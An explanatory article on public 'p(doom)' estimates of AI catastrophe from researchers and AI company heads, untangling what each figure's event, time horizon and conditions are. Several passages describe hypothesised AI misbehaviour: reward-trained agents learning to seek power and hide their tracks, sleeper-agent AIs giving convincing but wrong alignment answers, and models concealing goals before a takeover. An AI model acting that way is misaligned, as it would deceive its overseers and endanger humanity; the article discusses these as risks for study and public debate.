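# P(doom): the probabilities of AI catastrophe that alignment researchers and lab leaders have stated in public

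## What a p(doom) figure measures, and Paul Christiano's numbers as an example

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe for humanity. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. People usually give the figure as a percentage. Someone who says "my p(doom) is 20%" is reporting a degree of belief, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency.

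The programmer Tim Tyler appears to have been the first to use the term, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. Tyler, a sceptic, was writing about predictions of the end of the world in general. He wondered why p(doom) had "apparently been so consistently overestimated", and suggested that people who forecast disaster get attention for it. For more than a decade, the term was used mostly by the forum's readers and AI researchers. It reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and after Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, began to warn about where AI was heading. That December, Business Insider India's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) described a "morbid question" going round the technology industry.

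Three other terms often appear alongside p(doom). Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future, whether or not people survive. Most of the worry behind high p(doom) figures is that developers may build superintelligence before they know how to align it, and then be unable to regain control.

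### What a speaker can leave out

Two people who both give a p(doom) of 20% may mean different things. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) urged people worried about AI to drop the term, partly for this reason. King listed some of its meanings, including the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, the probability that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the probability that we die shortly after superintelligence is built, if it is built. A listener needs four pieces of information to tell such claims apart.

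A p(doom) figure depends on which event "doom" refers to. It may mean human extinction, an AI takeover that people could survive, or existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on King's essay, illustrated the confusion this causes with an invented conversation. Alice puts her p(doom) at 90%, meaning the probability that humanity loses control. Bob thinks loss of control is 95% likely, but he answers 5% because he takes "doom" to mean that AI kills everyone. Alice wrongly concludes that they disagree about how likely humanity is to lose control, and she misses their real disagreement, which is that Bob considers losing control an acceptable tradeoff.

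The time horizon is the period in which the event must happen to count. A longer horizon can raise the probability of a given event but can't lower it. According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently counts a catastrophe at any point in the indefinite future. A horizon can also start from an event instead of from today, as in "within ten years of powerful AI", in which case the figure isn't tied to a calendar date.

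Then there are the assumptions. A conditional probability is the probability of an event on the assumption that something else happens. If S is the building of superintelligence by some date and C is the catastrophe, the two kinds of figure are related by

P(C) = P(S) × P(C given S) + P(not S) × P(C given not S).

Suppose someone thinks that superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, that it would cause catastrophe half the time, and that AI poses no such danger without it. They can truthfully say 50% if asked to assume superintelligence, and 20% otherwise. Their answer also depends on whether they assume that nobody tries to prevent the catastrophe or allow for the attempts they expect from governments and companies.

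Finally, the speaker may be giving an independent impression, based only on their own reasoning, or an all-things-considered estimate, which also gives weight to other people's views. A researcher whose own arguments point to 60%, but who knows that equally well-informed colleagues say 5%, might reasonably bet as if the probability were 25%. The researcher could honestly give either 60% or 25% to an interviewer who asks for "your p(doom)" without specifying which kind of estimate they want.

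### Christiano's figures of April 2023

Paul Christiano is one of the few people to have published a full breakdown of their p(doom). He led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. He later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, and now runs the Alignment Research Center (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). On 27 April 2023 he published a short post called "My views on 'doom'" to clear up confusion after people misinterpreted a few numbers he had quoted on a podcast.

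His way of doing so was to answer several versions of the question separately. He gave three totals:

- 22% for an AI takeover;
- 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete;
- 46% for humanity having "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years.

The 22% is the sum of two probabilities. Christiano gave 15% to humans building AI systems that take over, which includes anything that happens before human cognitive labour is basically obsolete. He gave another 7% to a slower route, in which the AI that humans build does not take over but builds smarter AI, and a takeover comes later.

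The 20% also has two parts: 11% for most humans dying because of an AI takeover, and 9% for most humans dying for other reasons, such as wars or terrorist attacks deadlier than today's. The 9% covers deaths that the building of AI causes directly and deaths in the upheaval that soon follows. Christiano told a reader that "most" meant more than half of humanity, so the 20% includes outcomes short of extinction. He never gave a separate figure for extinction alone. He thought there was a good chance of bad futures in which people survive, mainly because AI systems might care about humans a little. He added that it matters whether the probability of everyone dying is 10%, 50% or 90%, but that the answer made little difference to his own priorities.

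The 46% is the sum of three probabilities: the full 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for ruining the future in some other way during a period of accelerated technological change. Christiano's examples of the last were driving ourselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments. Takeover accounts for less than half of the 46%, so readers who take that figure as the probability of machines seizing power are misreading it. Lists that give Christiano a single p(doom) of 50% have rounded this broadest total and left out his two narrower figures.

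The three totals describe overlapping sets of futures, and adding them gives a meaningless 88%. A takeover that kills most people within ten years belongs to all three, so the sum counts it three times. Splitting the futures into groups that exclude one another removes the problem:

| Outcome | Probability | Part of the 22% (takeover) | Part of the 20% (most humans die) | Part of the 46% (future irreversibly messed up) |
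|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, and most humans die within ten years | 11% | yes | yes | yes |
| Takeover, without most humans dying in that time | 11% | yes | no | yes |
| No takeover, but most humans die | 9% | no | yes | yes |
| No takeover or mass death, but the future is ruined in another way | 15% | no | no | yes |
| None of these | 54% | no | no | no |

The second row is 22 minus 11, and it depends on an assumption about timing. Christiano put a ten-year limit on the deaths and the 46%, but not on the takeover figure. A reader pointed out that some of the takeovers in the second row might still kill most people later, so 11 divided by 22 would understate how deadly he thought a takeover would be. Christiano answered that almost all of his takeover probability fell within the ten years, and that his views were not precise enough to draw the distinction.

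The 54% in the last row is also not a forecast that things go well, because the breakdown has no category for catastrophes that are very long but temporary. A commenter on another forum gave the example of an immortal dictator whom AI keeps in power for a thousand years and who then falls. That future would be bad but not irreversible.

### What the figures assume

One reader asked Christiano whether the numbers allowed for efforts at prevention. He replied that they were "all-things-considered estimates" that included the fact that people will do their best to prevent AI risk. He was using the phrase to answer a question about prevention, and he gave no figure for how far he had moved towards other people's opinions.

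Christiano first put the chance of takeover at perhaps 50% with no policy effort, against 22% with realistic efforts. He then said that the 50% was closer to his estimate for takeover by AI systems that humans build, which made 15% the figure to compare it with. On these numbers, the efforts he expected people to make cut the risk from human-built AI by more than two thirds. If people never made any effort, he thought an eventual takeover was quite likely, "maybe more like 80-90%", provided that nothing else went wrong first.

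He was uneasy about the exercise, though, and doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent counterfactual. His unease was reasonable, because companies have commercial motives to make their products behave well, and it is hard to say where good engineering stops and an effort to avoid takeover starts. In his hypothetical, developers still sold AI to police forces and armies, which used it to enforce the law and win wars, but legislators passed no large set of new laws against AI.

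In the same exchange, two figures were compared even though they rested on different conditions. The commenter who had raised the subject put the chance of a bad outcome above 95% if governance was absent or mostly ineffective, and Christiano compared this with his own 50%. The commenter then explained that the 95% assumed that whatever people tried was insufficient for the actual danger, not that nobody tried. That condition nearly assumes the bad outcome, since insufficient measures would prevent a takeover only by luck. Christiano's condition allows for the problem being easy, and he thought it might be easy enough for firms to solve simply because they want a good product. He still saw a real disagreement. He had little idea how hard the problem was, and no argument had persuaded him that takeover was a very strong default. He said that someone confident that the problem was real and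 hard might reasonably hold takeover probabilities twice as high as his.

### How much precision Christiano claimed

Christiano called the numbers best guesses meant to communicate what he believed, and they did not come from a calibrated model. He also warned that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Sometimes new evidence explained the change, but usually the number was just an imprecise expression of a belief that drifts. He wrote that readers should treat the percentages as having "0.5 significant figures". One significant figure is enough to separate 20% from 30%, and he was jokingly claiming less precision than that, so the gap between his 22% and his 20% is not meaningful. He made the parts of the breakdown consistent with one another, so the fact that they add up exactly is no evidence that they are accurate.

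He also said that only the 15% for takeover by human-built AI had much to do with his day job, and that on the rest he was "just a person who's thought about it a bit in passing". He did not recommend deferring even to the 15%, and definitely not to anything else. By his own account, then, 31 of the 46 points in the figure others quote most come from guesses outside his field.

### The 2026 statement

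On 9 September 2026 Christiano announced that he was joining OpenAI's board. The day before, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic had resigned in protest at how firms were developing AI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he was joining "the OpenAI nonprofit board, serving on the Safety and Security Committee". That nonprofit is the OpenAI Foundation, the name used in Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), while Patel referred only to OpenAI's board. As a director, Christiano helps oversee safety but does not manage the company's research.

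In the statement he warned that AI capabilities could soon advance so fast that people suffer a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", and he called the risk meaningful. He thought AI might soon automate AI research completely, though his forecast of several months to several years was very uncertain. Each improvement would then yield more and better automated researchers, and within six months the field might make more algorithmic progress than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Developers also train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide their tracks. If anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, Christiano expected people to lose control of it permanently, and "then most people could die". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on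 track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Christiano gave numbers only in a footnote, where he put the "all-things-considered risk" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He repeated there that he had no model that produces precise or stable estimates.

This 15% covers a different period from the 15% he gave in 2023. The earlier figure was for takeover by human-built AI at any time, while the later one covers only three years. Unless he thinks the danger ends in 2029, his estimate with no time limit must now be above 15%. In 2023 he expected a fairly long wait for powerful AI, and the notes to an earlier interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*, give his timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Some of the increase in near-term risk may come purely from expecting powerful AI sooner, even if he thinks its arrival would go no worse than he did before.

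Two months later, in an interview with Patel published on 16 November 2026, Christiano gave a higher estimate. Speaking as a private citizen, he said that the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He put the risk at significantly more than 10% if developers moved at full speed, without precautions that significantly slowed them down. He also saw maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down. If people lost control in half of those cases, the risk would be about 17%, which is consistent with his full-speed estimate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that Christiano had called a takeover a high risk within three years at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto a week before the interview.

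The headline presented a comparison between two round numbers as an estimate. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) opens with a different summary, a 50% chance of disaster if we press ahead as fast as we can, which has a condition but no time horizon. It is hard to tell from Christiano's words alone how far he had moved since September. Measured as a ratio, 4% is already nearer to 10% than to 1%, since 4% is four times 1% and 10% is only two and a half times 4%. But Constantin reports that Christiano cited new evidence, hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, so at least part of the rise was probably a real change of mind.

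## What alignment researchers and writers on AI risk have said

Few people have broken down their figure as Christiano did. Most have given a single number in a podcast or social media post, and readers have to work out from the speaker's other remarks which event it refers to, over what period and under what conditions. Much of their disagreement is about whether lessons from AI systems weaker than people will still hold once the systems are far stronger.

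### Yudkowsky and near-certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Lists of p(doom) estimates put his above 95%, often with no date or definition. The title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a better guide to his view. They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, literal human extinction will follow, but they don't say by when.

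His figure is therefore a conditional probability, and his overall estimate would be lower if he thought governments might stop the technology.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that developers train an AI system by rewarding certain behaviour, but many different drives can produce that behaviour. In one of their examples, an AI that has learned to paint a barn red might care about smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and its trainers couldn't tell which by looking at the barn. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, yet people invented contraception. They argue that a much more capable AI would find new ways to satisfy its drives, and that for most drives the best way would not involve keeping people around, since people use resources and might interfere. They expect humanity to lose a conflict with such an AI as surely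 as a person loses at chess to the best program.

One reviewer of the book put the probability of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at only 2.6%. The reviewer listed five ways in which humanity might escape, and estimated each on the assumption that the others had failed:

- nobody builds superintelligent agents (10%);
- ordinary training turns out to align them well enough (70%);
- researchers find better methods that do (70%);
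- an AI tries something terrible and fails, and people shut the technology down (60%);
- even a superintelligence could not kill or disempower everyone (20%).

Multiplying the chances that each escape fails gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. The reviewer argued against the comparison with evolution on the grounds that evolution never tried to stop people using contraception, whereas developers deliberately train AI to behave well in many kinds of situation and can punish the behaviour they fear most.

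The calculation depends on conditional estimates that are hard to make. If ordinary training fails, it may be because AI systems have learned to hide their goals. Researchers would then be less likely to find the fault, and an AI would be less likely to make a clumsy early attempt that alarms everyone. Lowering the third estimate to 30% and the fourth to 20% raises the result to 12%. The reviewer also gave about an 8% chance that AI would be the means of extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, so 2.6% isn't the reviewer's whole p(doom) as most people use the term.

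*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It website, quotes the estimates of well-known AI scientists but objects in a note to giving a p(doom) at all. The note calls the practice defeatist and argues that a single probability hides what the speaker expects society to do. One person may say 80% because they think nobody can prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think people can prevent it but won't. If listeners mistake the second view for the first, they may give up on measures that would have worked. The note also complains that people in Silicon Valley trade the numbers "a bit like baseball cards", and argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be more than enough reason to shut down the whole field.

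The complaint about society's response applies to most of the published figures, but it is a reason to give several conditional figures, as Christiano did when he compared 15% with 50%, rather than none. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, also gave a figure that depends on society's response. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he wrote that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% given the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

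The website also denies Hinton's claim, made in a video, that Yudkowsky is 99.999% confident, and calls that "an insane degree of confidence". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely, has gone further. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives his figure as 99.99%, without specifying the event or the time period, and in March 2024 he posted that he was at 99.999999%. Humanity's chances would be one in 10,000 by the first figure and one in 100 million by the second. It is hard to see what evidence about an event that has never happened could distinguish the two figures, so both are best read as "almost certain".

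### Leike's range and Irving's 50%

In an 80,000 Hours interview released in August 2023, Rob Wiblin asked Jan Leike, then co-lead of OpenAI's project to align superintelligence, for the probability of "a very bad outcome from AI". Leike doubted that the question was useful. He said that his answer would depend more on his mood than on the state of the world, and that people still had a great deal of control over how things went. Wiblin then offered his own guess, more than 10% and less than 90%, and Leike replied, "That's probably the range I would give too." Some lists give 10–90% as Leike's estimate, but Wiblin chose those limits and Leike agreed to them. Neither man specified a period or a condition.

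A range is an odd answer here, because a probability already expresses uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks that aligning superintelligence is equally likely to be easy, with a 10% chance of catastrophe, or hard, with a 90% chance. Their overall probability is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 50%.

Leike's range could mean that he would bet as though the chance were 50%, but would move within the range if he learned how hard the problem was. It could also mean that he has no reason to prefer one number in the range to another. His remark about his mood fits the second reading better, and Wiblin said that the exact number within the range would hardly affect his daily decisions. Taking the midpoint and giving Leike a p(doom) of 50% assumes the first reading.

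Leike has since become more hopeful, but *Alignment is not solved*, which he published in January 2026 after moving to Anthropic, gives no new number. He wrote that he was more optimistic about alignment than ever, because fairly simple changes to training had made models much better behaved during 2025. However, researchers could still read and understand what those models did. Many current methods will no longer work in the same way once models act in ways that people can't follow, and he called that problem unsolved. He hopes to avoid facing it directly by building an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to take over the work.

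Others found the same progress more reassuring. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer reported that his lower estimate applied even if alignment research made no further progress.

Geoffrey Irving is less willing to trust evidence from today's models. In October 2026 Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a figure of 50%, conditional on someone creating superintelligence, and presented it as a measure of his own uncertainty. Reports of the figure don't define the catastrophe or give a time horizon. In an interview that Tom Reed (2026) recorded in June for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving had said that he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years, though it might take 10 to 20. He said the leading companies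 all plan to train models to have good characters, to have models help supervise themselves as they get stronger, and to watch closely for bad behaviour. He thought this could work but saw no strong argument that it would, because none of the companies' evidence comes from superintelligence.

Irving's example of what can go wrong was Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. When they trained it on poetry as well, it stayed polite on factual questions but readily wrote horribly racist poems. This failure was harmless and easy to notice, so it can't show how a superintelligence would behave, but it shows why Irving doesn't assume that good behaviour will carry over to new kinds of task by default.

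Irving's 50% and Leike's 10–90% both mostly reflect uncertainty about whether present methods will keep working. The clearest difference is that Irving's figure is conditional on superintelligence.

### Ord, Hubinger and the events of September 2026

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the probability of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 over the following hundred years. This was the largest part of his 1 in 6 estimate for all existential risks, which also include engineered pandemics and nuclear war. His definition of existential catastrophe covers more than extinction, and his figures take into account the efforts he expected people to make to reduce the risks. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 3% to 30% for AI. Some lists date his 10% estimate to October 2023, when a news article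 discussed the 1 in 6 figure, but he does not seem to have published a revised number.

In 2023, an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, for the probability that she would die from AI before 2100. She said "like 20 percent or something", according to the If Anyone Builds It website. Because the question was about her own death, her estimate covers a disaster that killed her along with a third of humanity, but not an AI takeover that she survived.

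Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, made the claim with the most narrowly defined outcome and one of the shortest deadlines. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned the day before Christiano announced that he was joining OpenAI's board. Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, which he had joined only that July (TechSpot, 2026). When he left, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally thought the chance was ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

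By the next day, Coxon's post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Researchers had been giving similar figures for years, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described a panic as millions of people learned this. Some readers thought Hubinger's post was marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing.

Hubinger's estimate is for the death of all humans by September 2036, while Coxon's "end of the decade" suggests about 2030. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* conflated the two statements when it reported a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Hubinger's figure is only a lower limit, which both 11% and 60% would satisfy.

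In remarks quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. He had also written in an earlier essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, that most current language models were pretty well aligned. If nearly all of his risk comes from superintelligence, his probability of extinction given superintelligence must be higher than 10%. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2036 would need to put that probability above 20%.

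Lists of P(doom) estimates put both Ord and Hubinger at around 10%, but Hubinger's claim is much stronger. Ord's 10% covers a century and includes catastrophes that people survive, while Hubinger expects at least as much risk of extinction alone within a decade. If Ord's risk were spread evenly, it would be about 1% per decade, though he did not say that it was even, and much of it might fall in a few dangerous years.

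Axios noted that people at an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for "enormous uncertainty", but almost nobody outside the company would board a plane with those odds. Both reactions are reasonable. Being unsure how a technology will turn out is no reason to treat the risk as small, and people normally expect an aircraft maker to remove that kind of uncertainty before passengers fly.

### Alexander, Bengio and Hinton

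The other well-known estimates have no clear deadline. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (13 March 2023), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, put the chance of human extinction from AI at "probably around 33%". He said that he went back and forth more than he could justify. He did suggest imagining AI as clever as a human genius in the 2030s and AI able to kill everyone in the 2040s.

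Alexander's argument depends on that gap. He expected that before any AI could invent weapons that kill everyone, there would be many AIs as clever as the greatest scientists and at least somewhat cooperative. These could work on alignment and defences with all the computing power and human help they needed, while a hostile AI would have to work in secret. He thought the cooperative AIs would probably succeed first.

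The pessimists Alexander had talked to replied that some of the helpers might be sleeper agents, meaning AI systems that behave well only until they can safely pursue other goals. If asked to solve alignment, these systems would give a convincing but wrong answer. Alexander thought much depended on whether people could check a solution they could not have invented. Many people can check a result in calculus, but nobody can check a string of meaningless characters that an AI promises will work. Leike's plan to hand alignment research to AI faces the same difficulty. He answers that the first such AI would be only about as good as human researchers, who could follow its work because it would be in their own field.

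Alexander also admitted that his case would fail if AI jumped from below human level to far above it, because there would be no helpers. He took the gradual progress of the previous few years as evidence against such a jump. The reviewer who arrived at 2.6% still listed his estimate as one in three after Yudkowsky's book came out, but cited no newer statement from Alexander.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers who began to warn about AI in 2023, said that year that he "got around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". Unusually, he also gave some of the estimates behind his answer. He thought there was a 50% chance of AI reaching human-level capabilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity at scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25%, which is consistent with his 20% only if he also allowed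 at least a one-in-five chance that the attack would fail or fall short of catastrophe. He may have done so, since these were not his only inputs, or he may have been rounding. The decade applies to the arrival of human-level AI, so the catastrophe could come later. Lists of P(doom) estimates still use his 2023 figure.

In June 2024 Geoffrey Hinton told an audience at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that he personally thought the existential risk was more than 50%. He said he did not usually give that figure because other people thought the risk was lower, and that an estimate that took account of the views of everybody he knew would be 10–20%. He gave no time horizon for either figure.

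This is a large adjustment. If Hinton's own view was 50% and the other people averaged 5%, a weighted average of 10–20% gives his view a weight of between a ninth and a third. He sounds much more or less worried depending on which figure is quoted. The If Anyone Builds It website quotes only the figure above 50%, and Axios only the 10–20%, which it describes as the chance of human extinction. Hinton has warned against relying on either, telling CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

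| Speaker | Figure and date | Event | Time horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | above 95% (undated) | extinction | none | superintelligence built with anything like present methods |
| Yampolskiy | 99.99% (undated); 99.999999% (March 2024) | no definition found | none found | none found |
| Leike | 10–90% (2023) | "a very bad outcome" | none | none |
| Irving | 50% (October 2026) | no definition found | none found | superintelligence is created |
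| Ord | 10% (2020) | existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | allows for expected prevention |
| Hubinger | above 10% (September 2026) | death of all humans | 10 years | none |
| Alexander | about 33% (March 2023) | extinction | none | none |
| Bengio | about 20% (2023) | a "catastrophic" outcome | unclear | none |
| Hinton | above 50% on his own view; 10–20% after weighing others' views (June 2024) | "existential threat", not defined further | none | none |

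## What the heads of AI companies have said

The heads of AI companies have mostly been vaguer than the researchers who work for them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, is the main exception. He gave a figure three times between 2023 and 2025 and did not dispute an interviewer's figure in 2026, though the wording was different each time.

### Amodei's 10–25%

At a conference in July 2023, a journalist asked Amodei whether he was an optimist or a pessimist about AI. He guessed that things would go really well, but he saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong", as Oreskovic (2023) reported in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*. He had just sorted his worries into three groups: bias and misinformation now, people using models to do serious harm within a couple of years, and later, AI systems that act on their own and are hard to stop. He didn't specify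 which of these he meant by "go wrong".

By October, Dario Amodei's range was 10–25%, and he had described the event more clearly. Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) quoted his estimate of how likely it was that events would go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". The remark probably comes from The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), a podcast episode released eleven days earlier, in which he discussed the probability of catastrophe and then misuse. He specified the scale of the disaster but not its cause, so on a natural reading a war fought with AI or an engineered pandemic would count as well as an AI takeover, if it was bad enough. The event is also broader than extinction, because it includes catastrophes whose survivors rebuild civilisation.

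In September 2025, an Axios interviewer asked Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on stage for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," he replied, before giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go really, really well, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. He was presumably speaking loosely, since the two figures add up to 100% and leave no chance of an outcome in between. The article explained p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that Amodei had put human extinction at 25%.

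Emily Chang of Bloomberg raised the older range again in June 2026. According to the summary published with the extended interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei reaffirmed a 10–25% chance of civilisational collapse, but it was Chang who stated the range and used the word "collapse". She asked whether something Anthropic built might be the cause, and Amodei said he hoped not, without disputing the number. When she pointed out that he wouldn't board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing, he agreed that 25% was too high and said Anthropic was trying to make the probability much lower.

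These statements give little reason to think that Amodei's view has moved. The top of his range rose from 20% to 25% within three months in 2023, but neither number was precise enough for the difference to matter, and the 25% he gave in 2025 was already the top of his range. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay quoted by NDTV, that civilisation was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. But a danger can be closer in time without being more likely overall, and he had never set a deadline for his estimates. In the same essay, he rejected the belief that doom is inevitable as both false and self-fulfilling.

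It is a little odd that his range has not changed in three years, when the technology has changed so much. Good and bad news would have had to cancel out almost exactly. He may just be repeating a figure he settled on in 2023 as shorthand for a risk that is serious but less likely than not.

### Whether Anthropic lowers the risk

Amodei argues that Anthropic's work lowers the probability of catastrophe more than it raises it. He told Chang that the danger comes from the technology itself and from a world of many countries and companies, where new companies fill any gap. On this view, others would build the same systems if Anthropic closed. He compared this to starting an airline that is ten times safer than its rivals but still can't guarantee that no plane will ever crash.

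The comparison leaves out an important difference. A passenger who picks the safer airline avoids the risk of flying with the others, but nobody can opt out of a catastrophe that a rival AI company causes. Suppose that one careless company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a second company starts up with a 1% chance. If the two risks are independent, the total becomes

1 − 0.90 × 0.99 = 10.9%,

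which is higher than before. The newcomer reduces the total only if it takes the careless company's place or makes it more careful. In this example it would have to bring the rival's risk down to about 9% just to break even.

Amodei described to Chang a "race to the top", in which trustworthy companies adopt good practices and the rest follow because they would look bad otherwise. But Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote that its staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. If a careful company makes its rivals hurry, it could add more risk than its own caution removes. Amodei's argument therefore depends on how competitors respond to Anthropic, which is hard to measure from outside.

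### Leaders who give no number

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview that the risk was big enough to take seriously. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in February 2024 that it was worth researching really carefully. Some lists record both answers as "above 0%". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more specific about the outcome. NDTV reported that he said in a lecture at Oxford on 20 May 2026 that there were still plausible scenarios in which AI had "a non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet".

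Taken literally, a "non-zero" chance of catastrophe rules out only complete certainty that it won't happen. One in a billion, one in a thousand and 99% are all non-zero. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths, and a one-in-a-thousand chance amounts to 8 million. There is a good reason to avoid complete certainty whatever one thinks of AI. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the old probability by a factor that reflects the new evidence, so someone who started at zero could never change their mind, even as the catastrophe unfolded.

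People don't usually mention a chance unless they think it matters, so Clark surely meant more than this, but his listeners couldn't tell how much more. Altman's phrase is slightly more informative because it connects the probability to a reason for acting, but it doesn't narrow the number down much, since even one in a thousand might be enough to take seriously when everyone's life is at stake.

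Altman's other remarks are a better guide to his view. *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of quotations compiled by ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, includes an exchange from October 2025 in which he answered "Yes" when asked whether he still considered superintelligence the greatest threat to mankind's existence. His answer ranks the threat above others but doesn't show how likely he thinks it is. In September 2026 he told Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, which called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war but gave no probability.

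In 2025, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, told a podcaster that he was "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios", but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", according to Axios. He may have meant that the risk is high if nobody responds to it and lower once people do. Pichai gave no figures, whereas Christiano gave one for each of those cases.

### From Musk's 20% to Andreessen's zero

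Elon Musk, whose companies make the Grok models, has put the probability of AI catastrophe at 10–20%, though news reports often quote only the upper end. After the release of Grok 4 in July 2025, he said he thought AI would most likely be good, and that if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave roughly 5–50% in a LessWrong Q&A in 2011. The wide range shows how unsure he was, and the estimate is too old to be a good guide to what he thinks now. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave 0–10% on a podcast in July 2025. Two months later, his co-founder Dario Amodei told Axios 25%. The two presumably see much of the same evidence, so either they weigh it differently or they had different events in mind, but we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

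Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of AMI Labs, is far more sceptical. In 2024 he put the probability below 0.01% and thought it less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. In September 2026 Axios reported his view that any estimate is a wild guess, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". A nuclear war is much more likely than an asteroid impact that kills everyone, so the later comparison allows for a far higher probability. He probably hadn't changed his mind, since people use whatever comparison comes to mind. Neither remark includes a reason for his confidence.

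Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who published a "techno-optimist manifesto" in 2023, appears on lists at 0%. If he means that literally, no evidence could change his mind. His reason, which Hays (2024) reported along with Amodei's objection to it, is that AI is just mathematics. But a missile's guidance system is mathematics too, and it is dangerous because of what it controls. Andreessen's argument might be a reply to someone who thinks a computer program could be wicked, but it isn't a reply to Yudkowsky or Irving, who worry that a very capable system will pursue something its developers didn't intend.

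| Speaker | Figure and date | Event, as quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 10–20% (July 2023) | "this will go wrong" |
| Amodei | 10–25% (October 2023) | something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation |
| Amodei | 25% (September 2025) | things go "really, really badly" |
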